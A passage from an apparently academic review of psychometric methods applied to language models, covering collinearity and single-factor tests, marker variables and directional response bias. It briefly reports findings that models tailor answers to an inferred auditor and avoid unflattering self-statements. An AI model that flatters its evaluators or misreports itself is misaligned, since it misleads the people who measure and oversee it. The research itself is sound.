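Averaging the runs under each prompt and treating each prompt as one case is sounder, but it requires many prompts. With six prompts and five unrelated scales, four scales will on average account for 80% of the variance in the fifth by chance, equivalent to a VIF of 5. With 50 prompts, the figure falls to 8%, equivalent to a VIF of 1.09. The same applies when the cases are models. If 50 models answer 45 questionnaires, as in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, 44 questionnaires will on average account for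 about 90% of the variance in the remaining one, even if all the scores are unrelated. A full collinearity test on such a table is therefore almost useless unless the researcher first combines the questionnaires into a few scores.

A third difficulty is that balanced keying can lower the VIFs even when a response bias affects every raw answer. Suppose a model has a directional bias that is stronger under some prompts than others and has a loading of 0.6 on each answer. If all ten items in each of five scales are forward-keyed, the VIFs are again 5.3. If seven are forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed, most of the bias cancels when the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers and sums the scores. The scales then correlate at 0.47, and the VIFs are 1.6. With five items of each kind, the bias cancels completely and the expected VIFs are 1.

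When scales are balanced, the bias cancels out of the scale scores, which is why psychologists balance them. A low VIF is accurate for those scores, but it doesn't show that the model has no directional bias, because calculating the scores removed the evidence before the test began. Balanced keying also doesn't remove the effect of a prompt that changes answers according to the meaning of the items, as the terrible-week sentence does.

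### What researchers can conclude from the VIFs

A high VIF based on enough independent cases shows that at least one scale largely repeats what the others measure in that set of rows. Researchers therefore shouldn't report five high or low scores as five separate findings. If all the rows come from one unchanged model, a constant trait can't have produced the correlations, so they must come from something that differed between the rows, such as the instructions, a persona or earlier answers. This conclusion depends on the study's design, because the same VIF in a table of 50 different models might come from overlapping traits.

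Kock's suggested remedies for high VIFs include removing items, removing scales and merging overlapping scales. These make sense if an analyst has accidentally split one scale in two, but merging five scales whose scores all depend on the same prompt produces one longer scale with the same dependence.

Low VIFs show that no scale is mostly predictable from the others across those prompts, which rules out a very strong factor running through all the scale scores. They don't rule out a moderate factor, a prompt effect that was the same in every row, or a bias that balanced keying removed. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, the measurement method can also lower the correlation between two measures. This happens when the method effects on the two measures correlate less with each other than the measures would without them. For example, if each scale had its own introduction and their wording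 varied independently, the extra variation could hide a real relationship and lower the VIFs.

Neither result says how anxious, lonely or trusting the model is.

### A shopping survey answered by four models

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, applied the usual validity checks to answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. Their 13-item questionnaire about Amazon product recommendations had scales for usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy. It comes from the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people adopt technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Each model completed the questionnaire 500 times, and 248 people completed it for comparison.

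Li and colleagues needed varied sets of answers from one model, but found that changing the temperature or the random seed added little variety. Instead, they picked one question at random and assigned it a random answer from 1 to 7. They then asked the remaining questions in random order, keeping all the previous answers in the prompt and taking the model's most probable answer each time. The rows of answers therefore differed only because of the assigned first answer and the order of the questions.

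GPT-4o's answers were very coherent, with three alphas of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for the people. LLaMA-2's alphas were lower, at 0.41 to 0.77. Li and colleagues also checked the loadings, the AVE and its square root, and whether usefulness and ease of use predicted intention to buy. They concluded that the models generally met the criteria and that the more capable models had better psychometric validity.

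The researchers didn't report VIFs, but their published correlations are enough to calculate them. The VIFs range from about 1.1 to 2.1 for the four models and from 1.4 to 2.5 for the people. (The scale labels in the correlation tables appear to be out of order, but this doesn't affect the range.) Every model would pass the full collinearity test, even though the researchers had created all the variation through the conversation.

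The test misses this because the carry-over was stronger within scales than between them. An assigned 7 for finding recommendations enjoyable probably affects the answer about whether they are interesting more than the answer about buying from Amazon again. This pattern produces high alphas and fairly low VIFs. It is also good evidence that GPT-4o understands which questions belong together, which is one thing Li and colleagues wanted to study. But the alphas can't show what GPT-4o thinks of Amazon's recommendations, since a different random number at the start could have led it to a different set of opinions.

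### Harman's single-factor test

Harman's test is older and uses item scores instead of scale scores. The researcher puts every item in the battery into one factor analysis and checks how much of the variance the first unrotated factor accounts for. More than 50% is the usual warning sign for common method variance.

Harman's test and the full collinearity test can give sharply conflicting results. The next table reuses the single-model example, with five scales of different lengths. In every row, the prompt alone makes the items correlate at 0.36. The last column uses the first principal component as the first factor.

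| Items per scale | Correlation between scales | VIF | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 5.3 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 9.8 | 37% |

All four batteries pass Harman's test, although a single factor causes every correlation, because noise in the individual items keeps the first component below 50% of the variance. The prompt's effect on an individual answer is the same in every row. Adding up the items averages out much of the noise, so the VIFs rise with the length of the scales, and the two longer batteries fail the full collinearity test.

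Conversely, a survey can fail Harman's test but pass the full collinearity test. Pyae (2026), in *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, surveyed 103 engineering students in Thailand after workshops on software for building AI workflows. The questionnaire had six scales of two items each, with no reverse-keyed items. The first factor accounted for 73.1% of the variance, far above Harman's limit. The correlations between scales ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, with a median of about 0.71. If all of them were 0.71, the VIFs would be 2.9, and the survey would pass the full collinearity test.

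It would pass only because two-item scales are noisy. A standard correction for noise is to divide the median correlation by the scales' average alpha of 0.82, which raises the correlation to about 0.86. The VIFs are then about 6, above even the more lenient threshold of 5.

Pyae offers two explanations for the large first factor. The students may have had one general attitude towards the software that affected their answers about its usefulness, its output and their enjoyment of it. Alternatively, collecting all the answers from the same people at one time may have made the answers more alike, in which case the correlations are upper bounds on the true relationships. Both seem reasonable to me, and neither statistic can distinguish between them. A tendency to agree could also have contributed, since agreement was the favourable answer on every item.

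*The biasing effect of common method variance* analyzes the deficiencies of Harman's test mathematically and strongly recommends against using it at all. Simulations in *Common methods variance detection in business research* suggest that only a relatively high level of method variance biases results. If so, missing a moderate amount does less harm than critics fear. The same article found that many business researchers check for common method variance but almost none report a problem. This could mean that serious bias is rare, or that the checks seldom find it.

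*Testing for common method bias in PLS-SEM using full collinearity VIFs* (WarpPLS, 2015), from Kock's own software company, describes the full collinearity test as more conservative than tests based on exploratory factor analysis, and arguably superior to them. Yet Kock (2021), in *Harman's single factor test in PLS-SEM*, shows users how to run one such test, Harman's, with the same software. The full collinearity test is more conservative for the two longer batteries in the table, but probably not for Pyae's survey.

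### Marker variables

A marker variable is a scale that researchers add because it should have nothing to do with the rest of the battery. If it correlates with the other scales anyway, they take that correlation as an estimate of the method's effect. In the simplest correction, r is the correlation between two scales of interest, r(M) is the marker's correlation with them, and the adjusted correlation is

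(r − r(M)) / (1 − r(M)).

The marker can even be meaningless. Researchers have asked people to rate statements about a nonsense word, "gavagai". Nobody can have a real opinion about it, so any consistent pattern in the answers must come from something else, such as a habit of agreeing.

This correction could work well for finding directional response bias in a language model. If the bias varies between prompts and makes all the forward-keyed scales correlate at 0.85, a forward-keyed gavagai scale of the same length should also correlate with them at 0.85. The adjusted correlation between the real scales is then zero, which is correct. But the terrible-week sentence gives the model a reason to report more worry and loneliness, and no reason to claim more or less gavagai. The gavagai scale's correlation with the real scales will be near zero, so the correction will leave their 0.85 correlation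 unchanged even though the prompt caused all of it.

A marker made of ordinary questions may be affected by the sentence, but then it is harder to argue that the marker is unrelated to the other scales. Marker variables also share a weakness with VIFs, because when the prompt is fixed, the marker has nothing to vary with.

The correction also assumes that the method affects the marker and the other scales equally. Podsakoff and colleagues cite several studies of human questionnaires in which the same method affected different items and constructs unequally. Researchers can avoid this assumption by estimating a separate effect for each item. But the same influence must still affect both the marker and the other scales, and the sentence about the terrible week doesn't affect scores on the gavagai scale.

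### The unmeasured method factor

Researchers can also add a method factor to the statistical model without adding questions to the survey. Each item then depends on two factors, one for its own scale and one shared by all items in the battery. The software estimates the shared factor from the answers.

Liang and colleagues introduced a version of this for partial least squares, the estimation method in Kock's software. That method represents each factor by a weighted sum of its items. *Assessing Common Method Bias* counted 76 studies that had used their version since 2007, tested it on simulated data and rejected it. A defender could reply that this criticism applies to partial least squares and that other software estimates the factor differently.

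Better estimation wouldn't show what the shared factor represents. In the single-model example, that factor would account for all the correlations, leaving none for the five scale factors to explain. Labeling it "method" would be correct, because the prompt caused the correlations. But 50 models that differed in one broad trait, such as general well-being, could produce the same correlations and therefore the same factor, and the label would then be wrong.

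With one model, researchers can at least record which prompt produced each row and test whether the factor scores differ between prompts. If the scores differ, the prompts explain some of the shared factor, and researchers can measure how much.

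## How much of the correlation comes from a habit of answering high or low?

Balanced keying cancels a directional response bias out of a scale's total, and researchers can also use the reverse-keyed items to measure that bias. If they average the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately, a bias pushes both averages the same way, while a trait pushes them in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues used this method to study 56 language models, treating each model as one respondent. Ten of the models were proprietary, and the other 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

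The models completed 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure a single trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO. The other 24 came from a battery on risk preference, with questionnaires on subjects such as impulsivity and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 20,993 people on the personality items and 1,507 on the risk battery.

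### Splitting the answers into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues describe an answer x as

x = m + k·(T − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), T is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the bias and e is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Apart from noise, the average answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are then

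F = T + b and R = 2m − T + b.

Subtracting one from the other removes b, and adding them removes T. So half the difference gives an estimate of the trait, and half the sum gives an estimate of the bias:

T = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers the 60 neuroticism items of the IPIP-NEO. It averages 3.1 on the 33 forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and 3.7 on the 27 reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". Its estimated trait is 3 + (3.1 − 3.7)/2 = 2.7, slightly calmer than the midpoint of 3. Its estimated bias is (3.1 + 3.7)/2 − 3 = 0.4, which means it tends to answer that much too high whatever the item says.

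A researcher using only the forward-keyed items would score this model at 3.1 and call it slightly anxious, while one using only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.7 to 2.3 and call it fairly calm. The two scores always differ by twice the bias.

These estimates need only one set of answers from one model, unlike correlations, which need many cases. But if answers to individual items scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of 1, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.13. Repeating the questionnaire at temperature zero wouldn't reduce that error.

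The same logic applies to lotteries. A risk-seeking model should choose the risky lottery whether it is option A or option B, while a model biased towards the label B will choose B in both cases.

### Are the differences between models differences in traits?

To compare respondents, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across all of them. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is

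cov(F, R) = var(b) − var(T).

The correlation, r, is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in the bias. Ignoring noise, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + r)/2. For example, if the models' traits had a standard deviation of 0.2 and their biases had a standard deviation of 0.5, r would be 0.72 and bias would account for 86% of the variation.

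| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agreed with "I worry about things" tended to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that rated one kind of item high tended to rate the other high too. In the equation, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

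The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items, among them Llama 3.2 1B and the 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen. Without them, the bias shares are still roughly 78% to 87%, so the result doesn't depend on them. It could have, because a model that always answers 4 has an estimated trait of exactly 3 and a bias of +1.

### Why scales without reverse-keyed items look so reliable

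The equation also predicts how a bias affects Cronbach's alpha. After researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers, the covariance between two items is var(T) + var(b) if they have the same keying and var(T) − var(b) if they have opposite keying.

The next table shows this calculation for a ten-item scale, using invented variances. For models, the variances are 0.06 for the trait, 0.55 for the bias and 0.39 for noise. For people, they are 0.30, 0.04 and 0.66. Excluding noise, bias accounts for 90% of the variance for models and 12% for people, both within the ranges that Meyer and colleagues found.

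| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Models: mean correlation | Models: alpha | People: mean correlation | People: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The models look more consistent than the people when there are no reverse-keyed items, even though the models hardly differ from one another in the trait. With five reverse-keyed items, the models' consistency disappears and the people's barely changes.

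Results on the real instruments were similar. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had a mean inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Alpha turns negative when contradictory answers to oppositely keyed items outweigh the effect of the trait. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the mean inter-item correlation at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

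The figure of −0.95 is probably less precise than its confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 suggests. Many of the 29 instruments are subscales that share a questionnaire with others, including six from one risk-taking scale and four from one sensation-seeking scale, so they aren't independent tests. But the pattern is strong, and it holds for the tasks as well as the questionnaires.

The correlation also stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tested on the open models. They varied whether a model could see the earlier items, whether it wrote its answer or the researchers read the probabilities it assigned to each option, and whether the answer scale ran in its usual order or in reverse. In some conditions, they filled the conversation with a real person's earlier answers. Models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters gave nearly the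 same results.

Reversing the answer scale for every item was unlikely to help, because a habit of choosing the first option would still move all the items in the same direction. Reversing it for only half the items might help, because the habit would push those items the opposite way from the rest. Meyer and colleagues suggest this as an easy remedy, but nobody has tested it.

### Are better models less biased?

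Among the open models, size made little difference to bias. The correlation between absolute bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 on the five personality traits, none statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their forward-reverse correlations were also weaker, but still outside the negative range of the human data. Ten models is a very small sample for estimating a correlation.

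How the proprietary models compare with people depends on the human baseline. Their bias equals that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, is about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and falls in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare them with the average of all the people, which removes random noise, and the models are consistently more biased than that average. But averaging thousands of people also cancels out the opposite biases of those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree, so many individuals would also be more biased than the average.

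On instruments with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the researchers also scored every model twice, once from each set. Their index of absolute bias was 0.09 for the average person, and it averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. It was higher on risk instruments (0.51) than on personality scales (0.30). They suggest that the training data may contain more about personality tests. If so, some of the lower bias on personality scales may come from familiarity with the tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) raises a similar concern that a model that has learned about a questionnaire may reproduce the profile expected from the scientific literature.

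### Models don't simply agree with everything

The best-known directional bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions in models, with some answering too high and others too low, even though models trained to please their users might be expected to acquiesce a lot. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

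Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, either as a neutral choice between two options or as a yes/no question about the first option. In English, the yes/no form raised the number of answers rejecting that option by between 31% and 203%. Most of the models also said "no" more often when asked "Do you disagree that…?", so Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

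The second part of that conclusion rests on an unsuitable comparison. In the neutral form, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. When the question is whether it disagrees with the first option, choosing that option means answering "no". A consistent model would therefore have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so 1,476 times. Braun found an increase because he compared this with 1,265, the count for the other option. With the matching baseline, all five models said "no" less often than consistency would require. In both yes-or-no forms, they chose the option named in the question less often than in the neutral form, which looks more like a habit of disagreeing than a preference for the word "no".

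A third possibility is that models miss the reversal in a reverse-keyed item. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) reports that every model it tested had trouble answering consistently when a question's meaning was reversed. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of real employees. For the statement "I usually resist new ideas", one model averaged 3.86 out of 5, while the employees averaged 1.86. That model answered most of the reversed statements as if they had been worded positively.

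Missed reversals make a trait look like a bias in the equation. Suppose a model's trait is one point above the midpoint and it misses every reversal. It will average 4 on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, which gives an estimated trait of 3 and a bias of +1. If it misses a share q of the reversals, its reverse-keyed average differs from the midpoint by −(1 − 2q) times the trait's distance from it. Missed reversals alone can therefore produce a positive forward-reverse correlation only if models miss more than half of the reversals.

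Capable models seem unlikely to miss the reversal in reverse-keyed items, though models with a billion parameters might. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, the correlations changed by no more than 0.08. A model that misses reversals would appear to answer too high on traits where it is high and too low on traits where it is low, whereas a true directional bias should keep the same sign. The researchers report that a model's bias is stable in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire, which is another reason to doubt that missed reversals explain it.

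### Could every model still have a stable trait?

The bias shares of 81–90% describe how models differ from each other, not how much of any one model's answers comes from bias. Suppose developers trained 56 models to be calm, so that their neuroticism averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their biases average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bias share is 90%. Yet every model is clearly calm, and in nearly all of them, neuroticism is further from the midpoint than the bias moves the average answer.

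Developers want broadly similar assistants, so this case isn't far-fetched, but it doesn't quite fit the data. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits, which isn't what we would expect from a group of very calm and agreeable assistants.

But an estimate near the midpoint could mean a moderate level of the trait, no reaction to the content, or a preference for the middle of the scale, which the equation leaves out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found such a preference in their survey. The median model chose the midpoint 38% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and an end of the scale 3% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

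Some individual models also score far from the midpoint. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek averaged 18.4 on the 12 neuroticism items of the BFI-2, or about 1.5 per item. Half of those items are reverse-keyed, so a directional bias cancels out of the score, and DeepSeek must have answered the two kinds of item very differently. Other explanations remain possible, such as social desirability, which Meyer and colleagues' equation counts as trait.

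Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found differences between models that a habit of answering high or low can't explain. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words, five times each, on qualities such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. Agreement between the models about the words accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the ratings. Another 16.9% came from models consistently rating particular words differently from the others, after the researchers had removed each model's general tendency to rate high or low. This share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from those of other models.

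This result makes it harder to argue that models differ only in how high they tend to answer. However, rating words isn't a self-report, and a distinctive way of rating thousands of words isn't the same as a level of neuroticism.

### When the items themselves are easier or harder to agree with

The response equation has no term for item difficulty, meaning how readily respondents in general agree with a statement. The equation in the single-model example included it as μ(j). If the forward-keyed items describe rare panic attacks and the reverse-keyed items describe ordinary calm, a respondent without any bias might answer the forward-keyed items 0.6 points lower than the equation predicts and the reverse-keyed items as predicted. The estimated bias would then be −0.3 instead of 0, and the estimated trait would be 0.3 too low.

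If the difficulty is the same for every model, it shifts all the estimates equally and doesn't affect the forward-reverse correlation or the bias shares. It does affect the estimate for a single model, so the bias of 0.4 in the worked example could partly come from the wording of the items.

One way to deal with this is to subtract the estimate that people get on the same items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did so with an index equivalent to the half-sum. The median of their 47 text-generating models was 0.21 human standard deviations above the human average. This shift is small because two larger ones largely cancel. The typical model agreed with forward-keyed items 1.20 standard deviations less than people did, and with reverse-keyed items 1.40 more. So these models differed from people mainly in distinguishing less sharply between a statement and its opposite.

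Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested newer models than Meyer and colleagues did, including GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Meyer and colleagues collected answers from proprietary models in April and May 2026, and the newest OpenAI and xAI models they tested were GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. GPT-6 Luna's index was 0.53 standard deviations above the human average, so a newer model isn't automatically free of the problem. However, these models were playing Lithuanian employees, so the figures don't measure their default behaviour.

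Meyer and colleagues measured default behaviour, which they list as a limitation because models given a persona might answer differently. They studied only two domains, personality and risk, and only models that had been through assistant training, so they can't say whether that training creates the bias. They also acknowledge that human questionnaires may be the wrong tool. An item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a life that a language model doesn't have, and stable traits might appear on scales written for models.

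### What the bias does to one model's scores and correlations

A constant bias, like a constant trait, adds nothing to correlations across 100 runs of one model. A bias could contribute only if it changed from run to run, for example with the prompt, so the 81–90% figure doesn't show that bias caused most of the correlation.

Researchers can check for this by calculating the half-sum for each prompt. If it varies with the prompt while the half-difference stays the same, the prompt is changing how high the model answers but not the measured trait. The ten conditions that Meyer and colleagues tested don't show whether this happens in any particular model, because the link between reverse-keying and reliability could persist across a panel even if individual models changed from answering too high to answering too low.

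A constant bias b toward high or low answers can still distort a score a lot. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the bias adds (1 − 2p)·b to the average. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) coded agreement as right-wing on 36 items of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire often used to place models on a political map, and as left-wing on 20. A habit of agreeing therefore moves a model's score to the right by 0.29b. On the test's social axis, where the split is 25 items to 10, the shift is 0.43b. Because the bias is constant, a researcher could repeat the test many times and get the same biased score.

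Repeatability can't establish a trait. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that the model Scout gave the same answer to a repeated personality item about 93% of the time, compared with about 73% for people, but Scout also contradicted itself on about 21% of opposing items. Not every artefact comes from the prompt, either. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias carries over from one scale to another within the same questionnaire, but less well from questionnaires to tasks. A researcher who checked a trait with a second scale in the same format could therefore easily measure the same habit twice.

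Passing the reverse-keying test doesn't prove that a model has a trait either, because its answers can be consistent when the prompt supplies the personality. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) gave simulated people, each with a persona in the prompt, 342 pairs of opposite adjectives such as "kind" and "unkind". On 83% of the pairs, the consistency score was at least 0.75 out of 1. The failures often involved the meanings of the words. More than 80% of the simulated people rated both "derogatory" and the archaic "underogatory" as extremely inaccurate, and some accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable" because each can sound like a compliment.

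## What else can a shared factor across questionnaires be?

A directional response bias affects answers regardless of what an item says, but a shared factor can also come from how models respond to the content. A model might deny anything that sounds like human experience, or anything that makes it look bad. It might also recognise a personality test and give answers that suit one. Any of these habits could make scores on dozens of questionnaires correlate, even if the models didn't differ in a trait such as neuroticism.

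The best-studied example comes from a study by Plisiecki and colleagues. They ran a separate factor analysis on each questionnaire and kept only the models' scores on its first factor, so that every questionnaire counted equally. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models and 45 questionnaires. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for only 12.0%. If the 45 columns were unrelated, the first component would account for only about 8% by chance, so the small sample can't explain the result.

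The 47.1% figure depends on the method, because a questionnaire's first factor keeps what its items have most in common and drops the rest. When *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* reanalysed the same answers item by item, the first component captured 19.2% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance is noise. Some items appeared twice in the battery, and the models' two sets of answers to them correlated at only about 0.53.

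All these figures describe differences between models, not variation within one.

### Claims about inner experience

The first version of *The Pinocchio Dimension* interpreted the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience, such as feelings, mental images and an inner voice.

Part of the evidence came from the meanings of words in the items. The researchers represented each item as a point in a space where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. They then looked for the direction in which items became more strongly tied to the first factor of their own questionnaire. Words such as "crying", "trembling" and "nausea" lay at one end, and words such as "permitted" and "comply" at the other. But the direction explained only 3.7% of the differences between 1,411 items. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the sign of each questionnaire's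 factor is arbitrary and mixing the signs blurs the pattern.

For each item, the researchers also divided the variance of the models' answers under the neutral prompt by the variance under the prompt that asked for a typical human's answers. If models disagree because some claim experience and others don't, they should agree more when they all answer for a human, making this ratio high. The ratio was 13.5 for an item about closing one's eyes and picturing a past scene, which fits that explanation. But it was also 15.7 for an item about working persistently until a task is finished, and 12.6 for one about caring how one dresses. A ratio can be high just because the models share a stereotype of the typical person, which makes the variance under the human prompt very small.

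Next, the researchers scored each model by averaging its neutral answers, giving more weight to items with high ratios. Across the 50 models, this score correlated with the first component at 0.864. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score and the component both come from the same neutral answers and so were likely to agree. The current version of the paper therefore calls this an in-sample check.

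The score's formula also gives every item a positive weight and doesn't flip any answers. A model therefore scores higher for choosing a high number on both "Is compassionate, has a soft heart" and "Feels little sympathy for others", so a general tendency to choose high numbers would raise the score. Plisiecki and colleagues argued against this explanation by showing that models differed more on high-ratio items than a general tendency to agree would predict. But in the later reanalysis, the distress-related part of the component correlated at 0.89 with a measure of that tendency. Only 14 of the 240 items that most clearly marked this part were reverse-keyed, so the original battery could hardly separate it from a tendency to agree.

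The low end of the component is also less clear than it first appeared. The first version described it as outward, reactive behaviour, largely because of items from the BIS/BAS scales, which measure reactions to reward and threat. One of those items, about getting "worked up" when expecting something unpleasant, correlated with the component at −0.76, while an item about feeling overwhelmed by emotions when upset correlated at +0.82. It would be strange if such similar statements marked opposite ends of a psychological dimension.

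A likelier reason is that the questionnaires don't all number their answers in the same direction. On some questionnaires in the battery, 1 means strong agreement instead of strong disagreement. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* found that this put near-synonyms at opposite poles of the second component in the raw data. The standard BIS/BAS form also uses 1 for "very true for me". If the study kept that order, some of the apparent contrast between experience and behaviour comes from the numbering.

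### Or a refusal to look bad?

The current version of the paper adds a better test of what the component means. Three psychology students rated 300 items on six qualities without seeing any of the models' answers. Plisiecki and colleagues could match 289 of these items to their correlations with the component, and they used all six ratings together to predict those correlations.

| Rating of the item | Correlation on its own | Coefficient alongside the other five |
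|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | +0.225 | +0.233 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.227 | −0.093 |
| Beliefs about other people or the world | −0.052 | +0.036 |
| Dependence on a human body or society | −0.031 | −0.011 |
| Pleasantness | −0.316 | +0.033 |
| Social desirability | −0.385 | −0.406 |

The coefficients are standardised, so an increase of one standard deviation in an item's social desirability goes with a drop of about 0.41 standard deviations in its link to the component. Inner-life content also predicts this link (95% interval 0.054 to 0.413), but less strongly. Pleasantness no longer matters once the model includes the other ratings, presumably because pleasant states are usually socially desirable too. Observable behaviour also no longer has a clear effect of its own.

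The six ratings together explain 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of what ties an item to the component remains unknown. The analysis was also exploratory, and the students barely agreed on which items depend on a human body or society. Still, the result changes how we can interpret the component. A model at the high end tends to agree with unflattering statements such as "I am confused about how I feel", so we could describe a model at the low end either as denying that it has an inner life or as avoiding saying anything bad about itself.

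The battery included eight items about gavagai, a nonsense word that survey researchers use as a marker variable. A model that agrees with them is neither claiming inner experience nor making itself look good, so if gavagai scores rose with the component, the component would have to partly reflect how the model uses the answer scale. The paper doesn't report that correlation and refers readers to the project's data. No gavagai item is among the 15 most strongly linked to either end of the component, but with more than 1,300 items in the pool, this is weak evidence against a correlation.

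### Splitting the factor in two

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki and others argue that the single component mixes two dimensions with different origins. Dimension A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and improper ambitions. Dimension B covers warmth, absorption in stories, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. A model can be low on A and high on B, such as a cheerful assistant that says it finds life meaningful and is never tense.

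According to the theory, assistant training affects the two dimensions through separate processes. "Persona installation" raises B by giving the model a warm description of itself. "Attribution gating" lowers A by stopping the model from making unsafe-sounding claims about itself, although it can still produce those claims when it answers as someone else. The drop in A is larger in some models than in others.

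This scheme puts laziness and a desire for power in A, and happiness in B. That is hard to explain if the items differ mainly in whether they describe inner experience, since happiness is as much an experience as distress. The grouping makes more sense if the items differ mainly in whether an assistant can respectably say them about itself. But the theory isn't entirely consistent. In the original answers, models withheld agreement from items about power as strongly as from emotional ones, whereas in the new data, the part of A that best survived rewording consisted of felt states such as being overwhelmed. The authors concluded from the new data that claims of inner experience trigger the gate.

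Gating makes a prediction about single models, and the study tested it on 41 of the original 50. When the quarter of models with the lowest A scores answered as themselves, their average agreement with distress items was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.47 when they answered as a typical human. In the quarter with the highest A scores, it barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. So the low scorers could portray a distressed person perfectly well. (Some of the difference between the groups would appear anyway, because models selected for low scores have more room to go up.)

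### Which results survive rewording?

A factor that depends on particular sentences is unlikely to be a property of the model. To check for this, the researchers wrote three parallel forms of their questionnaire. The first used original items, such as "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me." The second paraphrased that item as "Even little things can make me happy." The third replaced it with a different sign of the same tendency, "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason."

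| Comparison across the 41 models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same dimension, different forms | 0.84 |
| Different dimensions | 0.27 |
| Same items, eight months apart | 0.93 |
| Variance ratio of an item, original wording repeated | 0.54 |
| Variance ratio, paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Variance ratio, different sign of the same thing | 0.11 |

The scale scores were largely consistent across rewordings. A model that scored high on A in one form usually did so in the others, so A and B don't depend on the models having memorised particular sentences. But the items' variance ratios, which were meant to show how much each statement depends on claiming experience, depended mostly on the statement's exact wording.

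Agreement between forms doesn't rule out a response bias. All three forms had 20 forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items per dimension, so a tendency to agree would raise a model's score on every form. An index of that tendency correlated with A at 0.44 to 0.64 across the forms.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than rewording the items. When the instructions asked for "functional analogs" of human experience, scores correlated with those under the neutral framing at 0.60 for A and 0.43 for B. Noise can't explain that drop, because scores on the same items agreed closely after eight months. The original study found a similar correlation, 0.48, between the models' rankings under the two framings. So a model's rank among other models is partly stable, but it depends a good deal on how the researcher asks it to talk about itself.

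### Does training create the two dimensions?

The study then gave the final questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to run. For 67 of them, it could compare versions from before and after assistant training. B rose by 0.20 on average and went up in 62 of the 67 pairs. This result supports persona installation and shows that training can produce a pattern of self-description that persists across many items.

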